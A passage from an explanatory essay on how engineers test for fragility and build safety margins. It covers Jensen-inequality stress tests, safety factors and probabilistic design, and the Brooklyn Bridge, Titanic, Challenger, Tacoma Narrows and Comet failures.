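Even the ranking depends on which stress the tester applies. Bank 6 looks safe in the paper's overall rankings, which are based on varying economic growth, lending, credit losses and ordinary income, but not trading income. When the analysts varied trading income on its own, Bank 6 had the worst score of the 12 banks, with an H of −0.72. The next worst was −0.14. An analyst who did not know that Bank 6 depended on trading might have left that test out. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), a study of cybersecurity in critical infrastructure, also says that one configuration can be antifragile to one family of disturbances and fragile to another.

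The tester also has to choose which outcome to measure. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) tested five systems built from language models on bank-risk questions, then made the questions harder with contradictory claims, outdated figures, ambiguous references and extra detail. The quality of the answers fell by about a third in every system. Yet all five got a positive score on a measure based on Jensen's inequality, because that measure tracks how widely the apparent stress on a system varies, not how good its answers are. The paper states this and claims only that the variation might help a future system learn. A reader who saw only the positive score could easily conclude that stress had improved the answers.

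Some engineers now look for a different property, improvement over time. *RESMETRIC* (2025), a tool for measuring resilience, counts a system as antifragile if its responses to successive disruptions keep improving. *Beyond Resilience* likewise requires a system to do better on a retest after it has adapted. H cannot detect this improvement because it describes a fixed response curve, and a system that learns changes its curve.

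Curves can also change for the worse when conditions change. *Antifragile perimeter control* (Sun, Makridis and colleagues, 2024) describes how traffic engineers relate the number of vehicles in a city to the rate at which vehicles complete trips. Bad weather and accidents can alter the shape of that relation, so three readings from dry days may give the wrong answer for a snowstorm.

### Collapse outside the tested range

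Suppose a beam carries any load up to 100 but collapses under anything heavier, causing a loss of 50. Let H be the average of the outcomes at the lowest and highest test loads, minus the outcome at the middle load. Tests at 60, 70 and 80 give outcomes of 0, 0 and 0, so H is zero and the beam looks robust. Tests at 90, 100 and 110 give 0, 0 and −50, so H is −25 and the beam looks fragile. But tests at 100, 110 and 120 give 0, −50 and −50, so H is +25 and the beam looks antifragile, because extra load does no further harm once the beam has collapsed.

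Taleb and Douady's definition avoids this mistake because it covers the whole tail, whereas the shortcut uses only three points on the curve. Taleb and Douady describe buildings, bridges and nuclear plants that withstand stress up to a certain level as particularly fragile to uncertainty about the size of the stress.

*Communication-Aware Model Distributed Inference via Latent Representation Compression* (2026) applies a test based on Jensen's inequality to language models that work with compressed data. With little compression, performance barely changes and the measured curvature is close to zero. Under heavy compression, accuracy collapses, and the unevenness of the fall makes parts of the curve look convex.

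A clearly negative H is therefore stronger evidence than an H of zero. If the readings are accurate, a negative H proves that a single estimate at the middle stress understates the average harm from the two outer ones. It is also a sign that a slightly worse shock could do much more harm, and computing H takes only two extra runs. An H of zero supports a conclusion only about the range between the outer readings, and even there a narrow dip could lie between two readings.

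Taleb and Douady recommend repeating the test with larger steps to see whether the result holds. That would reveal the beam's fragility once a step went past 100. But Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious point at which to stop, and say that testers should never pretend to know the whole curve. They suggest choosing steps that cover the places where a tester suspects trouble. For example, a regulator might make banks hold capital against losses that have a 5% chance of happening. Traders then have a reason to prefer bets that have a 4% chance of losing heavily, and readings just above and below the 5% level could reveal those bets. The regulator knows where to look because somebody has worked out what traders have an incentive to do.

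Wider steps do not help if the model omits an important variable. Taleb and Douady concede that their test cannot detect such an omission, and give the example of an option-pricing formula that leaves out the risk that the other party will default. The test can show that a forecaster was wrong to treat unemployment as fixed, but only if unemployment is in the model.

Some exposures can be judged without data on extreme events because their losses are capped. A gambler who bets a fixed stake can't lose more than that, whatever the odds. The owner of an insured house loses only the deductible, however bad the fire. In both cases people can read the limit in an agreement instead of inferring it from a curve. Taleb and Douady add the condition that the insurer must not itself be a source of risk. An earthquake that destroys one house may destroy thousands of others and leave the insurer unable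 to pay.

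## How do engineers protect against failures they cannot foresee?

Engineers build in protection before they know exactly what will go wrong. Bridge builders, for example, do this because they cannot cap the losses from a collapse by contract or load the finished bridge until it breaks to find out where the harm accelerates. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes four practices common to many branches of engineering: removing hazards, adding spare strength, making systems shut themselves down, and putting several independent barriers between a fault and a disaster. All four require some knowledge of the system, but not a complete list of possible failures.

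### Removing hazards and shutting down

If a factory replaces a flammable liquid with one that can't burn, a spark won't ignite it, whether the spark comes from a worn cable, a cigarette or something nobody had thought of. Engineers call this inherently safe design, and Hansson recommends it as the first step, before enclosing the hazard. For the same reason, chemical engineers prefer a reaction that runs at low temperature and pressure to a hotter one inside a strong vessel. The designer has to know what the hazard is and that the replacement doesn't introduce a new one. Builders valued asbestos, for example, because it doesn't burn, but its fibres cause cancer.

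Self-shutdown relies on negative feedback, in which a departure from normal triggers the action that ends it. The safety valve on a steam boiler opens when the pressure gets too high, and a dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go. The valve works whatever made the pressure rise, so its designer need not foresee the cause. However, the designer must know to monitor pressure, how much of it the boiler can withstand, and how fast the steam must escape. The valve cannot protect a boiler so corroded that it bursts at normal pressure. Self-shutdown also requires a safe state, which a train can usually reach by stopping but an aircraft in flight cannot.

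### Safety factors

People have probably always made their houses and tools stronger than they needed to be, but they seem to have started putting a number on the extra strength in the nineteenth century. A safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the greatest load expected, so a bridge that will carry at most 500 tonnes needs to bear 1,000 to have a factor of 2. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. The civil engineer T. V. Galambos explains that such factors evolved from research and from experience with structures that performed well or poorly.

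On the standard account that Hansson gives, safety factors protect against five things:

- loads higher than expected
- materials worse than expected
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often assign probabilities to loads and materials, but the figures become unreliable at the extremes. Hansson notes that engineers often cannot tell from experiments whether a material's strength follows a gamma or a lognormal curve. Suppose the strength averages 100, with a standard deviation of 25. The gamma curve puts 16% of samples below 75, and the lognormal puts 15%. But the weakest samples matter most for safety, and below 40 the gamma curve puts about 10 samples in 10,000 while the lognormal puts fewer than 2, a roughly sixfold difference.

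The remaining items on the list are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and a calculation can't correct for its own mistakes. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge has a one in a million chance of collapse, but guesses that there is a 1% chance the theory behind the calculation is wrong. To adjust the figure, the engineer also needs the chance of collapse if the theory is wrong, which the theory can't provide. If the engineer guesses 1 in 100, the total chance of collapse rises to about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the two guesses. A further calculation to check the guesses could also be wrong.

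A safety factor avoids this problem because it guards against the effect of a mistake, whatever its cause. A factor of 2 covers any combination of errors, known or unknown, that leaves the structure with at least half of its calculated ratio of strength to load. But it covers only the kind of failure that the extra strength resists. Hansson points out that engineers use one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated loads cause. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had spare strength against the weight of traffic, but wind destroyed it in 1940. A safety factor therefore protects against an unknown kind of failure only to the extent that the failure resembles a known one.

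Whether safety factors protect against human error is disputed. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* argues that human error causes far more structural failures than anything else, and that safety factors by their nature do not cover it. The second claim seems too strong for small errors. A safety factor of 1.5 is enough if an engineer underestimates a load by a fifth, but it does not help if a builder leaves out the bolts.

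Safety factors can contain a lot of knowledge. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give an example from toxicology. Toxicologists find the highest dose that does no visible harm to mice, divide it by 10 in case humans are more sensitive than mice, and often divide by 10 again in case some humans are more sensitive than others. If that dose is 50 milligrams, dividing twice gives a limit of 0.5 milligrams for people. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the chemical acts on the body. But the rule assumes that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one, and evidence that a particular chemical affects humans much more than mice would call for a bigger divisor.

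Engineers also find it hard to learn from experience whether a safety factor is the right size, because a bridge that stands for a century may have needed all of its margin or almost none. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that most structures never collapse, so nobody generally knows how much strength they had in reserve.

### The wire in the Brooklyn Bridge

The main cables of the Brooklyn Bridge are an exception, because the chief engineer, Washington Roebling, learned during construction that part of their safety margin was gone. He had designed the cables to be six times as strong as they needed to be. In his January 1877 report to the trustees of the New York & Brooklyn Bridge, he explained that he did this because the wire might deteriorate, the makers of the cables might do imperfect work, and the load on a bridge nearly always ends up greater than planned. He also wanted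 to keep the wire well within its elastic limit, beyond which it would not spring back. He thought he understood the plates that anchor the cables better, so he accepted a margin of less than three for them. Only the weight of granite held the plates down, and he was sure that granite and gravity would not change.

The trustees bought the wire from J. Lloyd Haigh, a Brooklyn manufacturer whom Roebling distrusted. *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2* (Griggs, 2016) describes how Roebling had his men check every coil at the factory. Haigh replaced approved wire with rejected wire overnight or on the way to the bridge, then submitted the good wire for testing again. The inspectors became suspicious because the pile of rejected wire never grew. By July 1878, when Roebling reported the fraud, workers had spun as much as 221 tons of rejected wire into the cables and could not take it out.

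Roebling estimated that the cables were still at least five times as strong as necessary. Sayenga (2018), in *The Brooklyn Bridge Experiment*, quotes his judgement that this was "perfectly safe, provided nothing further takes place". His estimate looks cautious, because he had planned on about 3,400 tons of wire, and even if 221 tons of it carried no load, a proportional calculation gives a factor of about 5.6. A later account, *Brooklyn Bridge*, gives the reduced factor as four. Roebling also made Haigh supply about 150 extra wires for each cable for free. The specification had called for 5,282 wires per cable, and AISC (2011), an article from the American Institute of Steel Construction, gives 5,434 for the finished cables.

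The bridge opened in 1883 and is still in use. Roebling had allowed for poor workmanship, not for a supplier who cheated the inspectors, but the margin covered the bad wire because its effect on the cables was the same. Before he could decide to go on building, he still needed to know roughly how much bad wire there was and how a cable's strength depends on its wires. The margin gave him enough time and spare strength to find and repair the fault. The rejected wire is still inside the cables, and Sayenga wrote in 2018 that nobody could tell whether any of it had broken, because a continuous wrapping hides it.

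### The lifeboat argument

The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. Because people believed it could not sink, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and some 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they would be expected to save, and the same money would save many more lives elsewhere. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and an error could be disastrous.

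An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank. If the cost per life saved is $1 billion, the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 1% chance that the analysis has missed a flaw, and a ship with such a flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of sinking, the total chance is about 1 in 1,000 and the cost per life saved falls to about $10 million. When the calculated risk is very small, most of the danger comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

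The argument for precautions has no obvious stopping point, because any calculation might be wrong and engineers can always add another precaution. It is strongest for precautions like lifeboats, which help no matter what sinks the ship and don't depend on the analysis used to judge it unsinkable. A second set of lifeboats would help only if the first set failed, so doubt about the analysis supports adding it much less.

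### Designing for a probability of failure

Other engineers think the probability of failure should replace the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that strength and load both vary, so their ratio, the safety factor, varies too, and no single value of it has any engineering significance.

For example, let a structure have a mean strength of 150 and carry a mean load of 100, which gives a factor of 1.5 if one divides the first mean by the second. If strength and load are independent and follow bell curves, the probability of failure is

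P = Φ(−(150 − 100) / √(a² + b²)),

where a and b are the standard deviations of strength and load, and Φ is the same bell-curve probability as in the tinkerer's formula. If both standard deviations are 10, the square root is about 14.1. The gap of 50 between strength and load is then 3.5 times the combined spread, and the structure fails with a probability of about 2 in 10,000. If both are 25, the gap is only 1.4 times the combined spread, and the probability is about 8 in 100. The factor is 1.5 in both cases, but the second structure is almost 400 times as likely to fail.

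The geotechnical engineer Suzanne Lacasse (2022) makes this objection about slopes of soil and clay. She calls it illogical that building codes require the same safety factor for sites with very different amounts of uncertainty, and adds that a fixed factor gives a false impression of certainty.

To bring the second structure down to 2 failures in 10,000 without narrowing the spreads, its builder would have to raise the mean strength by half, from 150 to 225. If the spreads are wide only because nobody has measured this steel or this traffic, the builder could get the same safety by measuring them and narrowing both spreads to 10. Extra strength can therefore substitute for knowledge, but the builder still needs to know how wide the spreads are to work out how much strength to add.

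In practice, codes mix the two methods. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, explains that engineers express a failure probability P as a reliability index β, where P = Φ(−β). The two structures above have indexes of 3.5 and 1.4. The European building standards set a target of 3.8 over a working life of 50 years, which is a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. The target rises to 4.3 where a collapse would have severe consequences. Code writers derive "partial" factors partly from these targets. A designer multiplies each load by one partial factor, divides each strength by another, and checks that the strength is still sufficient, without calculating probabilities. Industry outside construction also still normally uses fixed margins to size components, according to *Probabilistic framework for product design optimization* (Keski-Rahkonen, 2017).

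Vrouwenvelder treats the probabilities as degrees of belief, which engineers revise as inspections bring in new evidence, because there is rarely enough data to count how often structures of a given type fail. Methods for analysing human error are still far from ready to be included in this calculation. To guard against hazards that designers overlook or that nobody knows about, codes also require that local damage, whatever its cause, does not spread until the whole structure collapses. A designer can check whether a building would stand after losing a column without asking whether a lorry, a gas explosion or a bad weld might remove it.

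Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilities are particularly useful for deciding which dangers to address first and estimating how much a safety measure would help. In most applications, though, too much is uncertain for them to give an objective chance of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. This seems right, and the worked example supports it. The probabilities showed a difference that the safety factor of 1.5 did not, but their accuracy depended on the assumption of bell curves.

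Neither method keeps a structure safe if conditions change and nobody repeats the analysis. Lacasse describes a clay slope at Gjerdrum in Norway that stood for a long time despite a very low calculated safety factor. Changes in land use made a stream erode the foot of the slope, and in December 2020 a landslide killed 11 people there.

### Barriers that fail together

Suppose a plant has three barriers against a leak, and each fails once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 times, or once in a million. Engineers can reach this level of reliability without making any single barrier very good or knowing why any of them fails.

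Now suppose that one event, such as a flood, disables all three barriers together 1 time in 1,000. The chance of losing every barrier is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the flood. A fourth barrier that the flood can also reach would barely reduce that chance. Engineers call the loss of several barriers to one event a common-cause failure. In 1986, for example, cold weather stiffened both the main and backup seals in a joint of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rocket.

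Testing the barriers one at a time would probably not reveal the problem, because the flood raises each barrier's failure rate only from 1 in 100 to about 1.1 in 100, and detecting that change would take a very large number of tests. Watching for joint failures would take thousands of real emergencies. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes by asking whether the barriers use the same power supply, stand in the same basement or depend on the same maintenance crew. This is a limited kind of designer's understanding, since it covers how the barriers are connected but not everything that could go wrong with each one.

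Barriers that work in different ways are less likely to share a weakness. Hansson's example is the Swedish plan to seal nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with bentonite clay and bury them deep in rock. The copper holds the waste in, the clay cushions the canisters against small movements and filters anything that escapes, and the rock makes the route to the surface as difficult as possible. The plan has more barriers than it needs by the usual calculations. Hansson defends the extra ones in the same way as the lifeboats. The copper might fail for a reason that nobody included in the calculations, and the clay might then hold the waste.

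### Testing propellers without an adequate theory

Engineers can also lack a good theory of how a device performs in normal operation. During the First World War, aircraft designers had to match propellers to engines but could not reliably calculate how a propeller would behave. One method treated each slice of the blade as a small wing. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* described the corrections this method needed as "far from satisfactory", because some of them rested on uncertain assumptions.

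William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University instead tested 125 propellers in a wind tunnel between 1916 and 1926 (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*). They designed the propellers in families that differed in blade twist and other features of shape, and also varied the air speed and the rate of rotation. Aircraft designers used the resulting catalogue for many years. The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti later made the tests a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. Durand and Lesley used parameter variation, the method John Smeaton had applied to water wheels, in which engineers systematically change the features of a device and measure what happens so that designers can choose from the results.

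Parameter variation can do without a theory of how a propeller produces thrust, but this programme was far from free of theory. The first 48 propellers were models three feet across, and a designer needed some reason to believe that a full-sized propeller would behave in the same way. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, listed about fifteen things that might affect the result, including the shape and stiffness of the blades and the density and viscosity (stickiness) of the air. He then used dimensional analysis, which relies on the fact that a physical law cannot depend on the units people measure in. If the model and the full-sized propeller have the same shape and surface, only five ratios matter. Durand argued that he could usually neglect the effects of viscosity, of the compression of the air and of the bending of the blades, which left

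T = ρ D² V² × f(V/ND),

where T is thrust, ρ the density of the air, D the propeller's diameter, V its forward speed and N its rate of rotation. A propeller three times as wide as the model, turning a third as fast at the same forward speed, has the same V/ND and should produce nine times the thrust. The theory supplied the form of the equation, and the wind tunnel supplied the unknown function f.

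Durand left out viscosity partly because his wind tunnel was too slow to account for it. A three-foot model of a nine-foot propeller would need three times the full-sized propeller's airspeed, so modeling an aircraft flying at 100 miles per hour would require a 300-mile-per-hour wind. He had planned the tunnel for little more than 60. He acknowledged that reasoning alone could not justify the omissions, and wrote that the law's authority had to come from experience. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) therefore compared the models with full-sized propellers on real aircraft. Other researchers used the data to improve the theory. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* drew on the tests to study how propellers work and to check the usual physical explanation.

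Tests can also expose what a theory has left out. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, recalls testing triangular wings at supersonic speed in the late 1940s. A new theory predicted that moving the thickest part of the wing forward would reduce drag, but in the wind tunnel it increased drag. The theory ignored friction, so Vincenti's team coated the wings with a glycerin mixture that dried faster where the air was turbulent, then dusted them with talcum powder, which stuck only to the wet areas. Air flowed smoothly over about three quarters of the wing with its thickest part further back but only a quarter of the other, and turbulent air causes more friction. Drag measurements alone could have shown a designer which of the two wings was better, but the powder also showed why, which designers could use for wings that nobody had tested.

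Durand's catalogue had a similar limit. It recorded the effects of everything at work in the tunnel, including effects nobody could calculate, but only for the shapes and speeds he had tried. He warned that air compression and blade bending could introduce errors when designers applied the results to other speeds. A designer who had only the tables would not have known to look for them.

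## When have safety margins failed for want of an explanation?

A design that relies on spare strength can fail because of an effect that nobody measured, as can one that relies on a table of test results. This happened with the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 and the Comet airliner in 1954. In each case engineers believed they had a safety margin and could quantify it.

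### Challenger's seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, kept burning gas from leaking out, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was meant to push the first ring into the gap between the metal surfaces and seal it. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

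The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the booster joint back to 1977, when engineers tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing rocket. The steel was strong enough, but the surfaces of the joint bent apart, although Thiokol had calculated that they would press together. Above about 40% of the maximum expected pressure, the second O-ring could stop sealing, so it was no longer a reliable backup. Some NASA engineers called the design unacceptable, but NASA kept it.

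On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of the primary O-rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol concluded that the gas had blown narrow holes through the putty and hit the rubber in jets. It calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches, and found in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted this difference of about 5% as a safety margin and kept flying. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, compared that with the 0.053 inches and told the commission that he had "a factor of two and a half".

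Officials used a similar ratio to argue that *Challenger* was safe to launch. On a flight in January 1985, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of its radius deep, and in an experiment a ring failed only when it was cut one radius deep. They called this "a safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, replied that they had misunderstood the term. If a new bridge carries its expected load but a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong with the joint.

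The depth of the erosion also varied between flights and between joints, and nobody could fully explain why. Officials therefore had no basis for ruling out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. Feynman compared their reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Thiokol did have a mathematical model of the erosion. Its first step used physical laws to work out the heat where the jet struck the ring. To get from heat to lost rubber, however, the modellers fitted a curve to data on a similar material:

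erosion = k × heat^0.58,

where k is a constant. They chose the exponent 0.58 because it fitted best, without a physical reason to expect it. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. The strength of the jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on the holes in the putty.

These uncertainties were enough to eliminate a safety factor of three. If a jet delivers twice the expected heat, the formula gives about 1.5 times the erosion. If the rubber then erodes twice as much as the formula predicts, as it did for some of the data points, the total is three times the original estimate, and a ring that officials expected to lose a third of its radius would lose all of it.

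Even a perfect curve would not have covered the worst danger, because the limit of 0.090 inches applied only to a ring that had already sealed. In April 1985 the first ring in another type of joint never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches, and gas reached the backup ring and eroded that too. Cold makes this failure more likely, because cold rubber springs back slowly as the gap widens. Thiokol tested this by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes. In a launch, the gap was fully open within 0.6 seconds.

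The commission estimated that parts of *Challenger*'s joints were at about 28°F (−2°C) when it took off on 28 January 1986. A joint in the right booster leaked, and all seven people on board died. Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them, and the commission found that the officials who made the final decision had not heard about the advice.

Feynman found a similar loss of margin in the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally planned to approve an engine for half the time two samples had run without failing. Cracks then appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit at that same time, which eliminated the factor of two. Officials argued that only a blade that broke right through counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman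 conceded that they might be right, since inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights, but he asked how anybody knew that cracks always grew slowly enough for that to be safe.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a much better theory than Thiokol's curve, and it worked well for the loads it covered. A lorry on a suspension bridge pulls the cables down where it stands and distorts the roadway. Engineers used to limit this distortion with deep trusses, stiff steel frameworks along the deck. The newer "deflection theory" accounted for the way the bridge's own weight pulls the cables tight. On a long span, a lorry hardly changes the shape of these tight cables, so the trusses do little to limit the distortion.

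Designers used the theory to make bridges more slender. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York, the last major bridge designed with the older method, had trusses 40 feet deep. STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* recounts that the Golden Gate Bridge had much shallower trusses despite its longer span, and that Othmar Ammann left out almost all the trussing on the George Washington Bridge.

For Tacoma, the state engineer Clark Eldridge planned an $11 million bridge with trusses 25 feet deep. The consultant Leon Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep and cut the cost to $6.4 million, according to another article in STRUCTURE. The main span was 2,800 feet long but only 39 feet wide, and weighed less than a third as much as the Golden Gate's.

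Moisseiff's bridge was designed for winds of 120 miles per hour, but it collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind that reached about 42. The push of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so this wind pushed on the bridge with only about an eighth of the force it was built to take.

The deck had been moving up and down in waves since construction. Observers once recorded movements of 48 inches in a wind of 3 or 4 miles per hour, while at other times the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35. Stronger wind did not reliably cause more movement, so nobody could have found the danger by extrapolating from mild winds to strong ones.

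On the morning of the collapse, a band on the north cable slipped and the deck began to twist, by as much as 45 degrees each way. The twisting changed the flow of air around the deck, and the changed flow twisted it further. Engineers call this torsional flutter. An ordinary swinging structure loses a little energy in every cycle and settles down, but in flutter the air supplies more energy than the structure loses. STRUCTURE rejects the popular explanation that the wind pushed in time with the bridge's natural rhythm, because swirls of air would have left the girders about once a second, while the deck took about four seconds to complete a twist.

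Extra strength gives little protection against movement that amplifies itself. If each twist were 5% larger than the last, starting from 1 degree, a deck that breaks at 20 degrees would last about 61 cycles, and one that breaks at 40 degrees would last about 76. At Tacoma's rate of 14 cycles a minute, doubling the angle the deck can survive would add only about a minute. (The real twisting stopped growing, and the deck lasted about an hour.) A designer does better to stiffen or shape the deck so that the growth never starts.

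Ammann and two other engineers investigated the collapse for the federal government. STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 2* reprints their conclusions, published in March 1941. They found that the bridge was well designed and built to resist all the static, or steady, forces that designers usually considered, including wind. It failed because its extraordinary flexibility allowed the wind to make it oscillate. They concluded that tests of stiffness against static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. Engineers had not realised that forces known to have wrecked much smaller and lighter bridges could affect such a large one.

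Those earlier wrecks had taught nineteenth-century engineers to build stiff, heavy bridges. John Roebling, for example, designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable in wind. But by the 1930s the best designers blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship, according to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transport department. Engineers had kept using deep trusses after forgetting why they mattered in wind. They then used the deflection theory to judge the trusses only by what they did for traffic, which made them look like a waste of money.

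The investigators also concluded that engineers already knew enough to build a safe suspension bridge of any practical length, and that more research would make such bridges cheaper. The replacement, which opened in 1950 and is still in use, has trusses 33 feet deep and open gratings in the roadway to let the wind through. Robert Scanlan's work on flutter in bridge decks came two decades later, and experts still disagree about parts of the explanation. But the builders relied on more than stiffness. Invention & Technology reports that wind tunnel tests helped them choose a safe design.

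### The Comet

De Havilland, the maker of the Comet, ran more tests than the rules required, and one of them kept the next from revealing a weakness. The Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service in May 1952. It flew so high that its cabin had to hold a working pressure (P) of 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, about 50% more than usual. The British rules required a cabin to pass a test at 1⅓P and allowed its material to reach its breaking strength at 2P. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P.

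The margin was partly meant to guard against fatigue cracks. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that de Havilland, the regulator and other experts believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. By 1953 experts were asking for more evidence, so de Havilland repeatedly pressurised the front section of a test cabin. It cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles, well beyond the planned life of 10,000 flights.

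On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba after only 1,290 pressurised flights, killing 35 people. The airline stopped flying Comets while engineers modified everything they suspected. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* notes that their list of possible causes included fatigue of the wing but not of the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

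Government investigators then put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin burst at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 1,830 more.

De Havilland had estimated the stress near the window corners at 28,000 pounds per square inch, averaged over two or three inches of metal. The skin could bear about 65,000, so it seemed safe even at 2P. After the tank test, investigators measured the strain close to a corner and estimated that the stress at the very edge was about 43,000. At 2P, the stress would have been 86,000, which should have torn the metal, but de Havilland's test section had survived 2P.

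The test section survived 2P because the metal at the corners stretched. When the pressure fell, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched spots, so they were under less stress the next time the cabin reached P. The strength test had protected the section from fatigue, and de Havilland then used the same section to measure fatigue. The Comets carrying passengers had never been to 2P, so they lacked this protection.

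The test section also represented a real cabin poorly, because a stiff bulkhead closed it off near the windows. De Havilland tested only one specimen, and the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's court heard that, among highly stressed structures built to the same drawings, some last at least nine times as long as others. If de Havilland's section had been one of the longest-lived, the shortest-lived might have failed after 2,000 cycles, even without the effect of the strength test.

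Engineers already knew about fatigue. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first article about it to 1837, and de Havilland had tested the Comet's wings for it. The mistake was to think that a large margin against bursting under a single load was also a margin against slow cracking. The court did not blame de Havilland, because its approach was accepted practice at the time. In 1956 British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already undergone strength tests. The Comet also had weak points besides its squarish windows. When engineers tested a later Comet with rounded windows, it cracked at the rivet holes, as University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows.

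### One margin for each way of failing

Suppose a structure can fail in n ways, and mᵢ is what it can withstand in the i-th way divided by the most it will face. Its real margin is then

m = min(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ).

Engineers who have not thought of a kind of failure will leave it out of their calculations, and if the margin against it is below 1, the structure will fail however large its other margins are. On the day it fell, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a margin of about 8 against the steady push of the wind and less than 1 against twisting. The Comet's cabin could hold twice its working pressure once, but a cabin tested in a water tank withstood repeated loading to working pressure for less than a third of its intended 10,000 flights.

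Margins can protect against unknown dangers, although there is a good argument that a margin presupposes a known way of failing. Extra material often raises several margins at once. Deep trusses that a designer included to handle traffic would also have resisted twisting, and thicker skin around the Comet's windows would have lowered the stress and slowed the cracking. But nobody can calculate how much protection of this kind they have.

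Tacoma is therefore also evidence for distrusting theory. An engineer who had never heard of the deflection theory would probably have built something like Eldridge's bridge, which engineers who have studied the design believe would still be standing. The theory was right about traffic, and that gave Moisseiff the confidence to remove stiffness that earlier engineers had learned from experience to include. But an engineer who remembered why Roebling built stiff bridges would also have kept the trusses. The danger came from partial understanding, where an engineer knew one purpose of a truss and assumed it was the only one.

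A practical weakness of the second reading is that unexplained margins are hard to defend. Eldridge's trusses would have cost $4.6 million more, and "we have always built them this way" is a poor answer to an expert with a calculation and a cheaper design. Someone who could explain what the trusses were for would have had a stronger case for the extra cost.

That explanation did not have to be complete. Tacoma's designers needed to know only that wind had destroyed flexible bridges, not the theory of flutter. De Havilland could have found the Comet's short life by testing a new, complete cabin, before anyone understood the stress at the windows. Feynman wrote that only full understanding could have justified confidence in the eroded O-rings, which seems right if NASA meant to keep flying with them. But NASA could also have changed the joint. Thiokol's Robert Ebeling wanted to keep the heat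 away from the seals altogether, which would have removed the danger without an exact explanation of how rubber erodes.

### The margins that held

These cases don't show how often unexplained margins fail, because they are famous for having failed. If 95% of margins lack a full explanation, about 95% of failures would involve such a margin even if explanations made no difference to safety. The Golden Gate and George Washington bridges also relied on the deflection theory, and both are still standing.

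NASA's managers made a similar mistake the night before *Challenger*'s launch. They looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but there were only three incidents in the twenty flights at 66°F or above. Anyone with the full list could have seen that cold was dangerous without knowing why.

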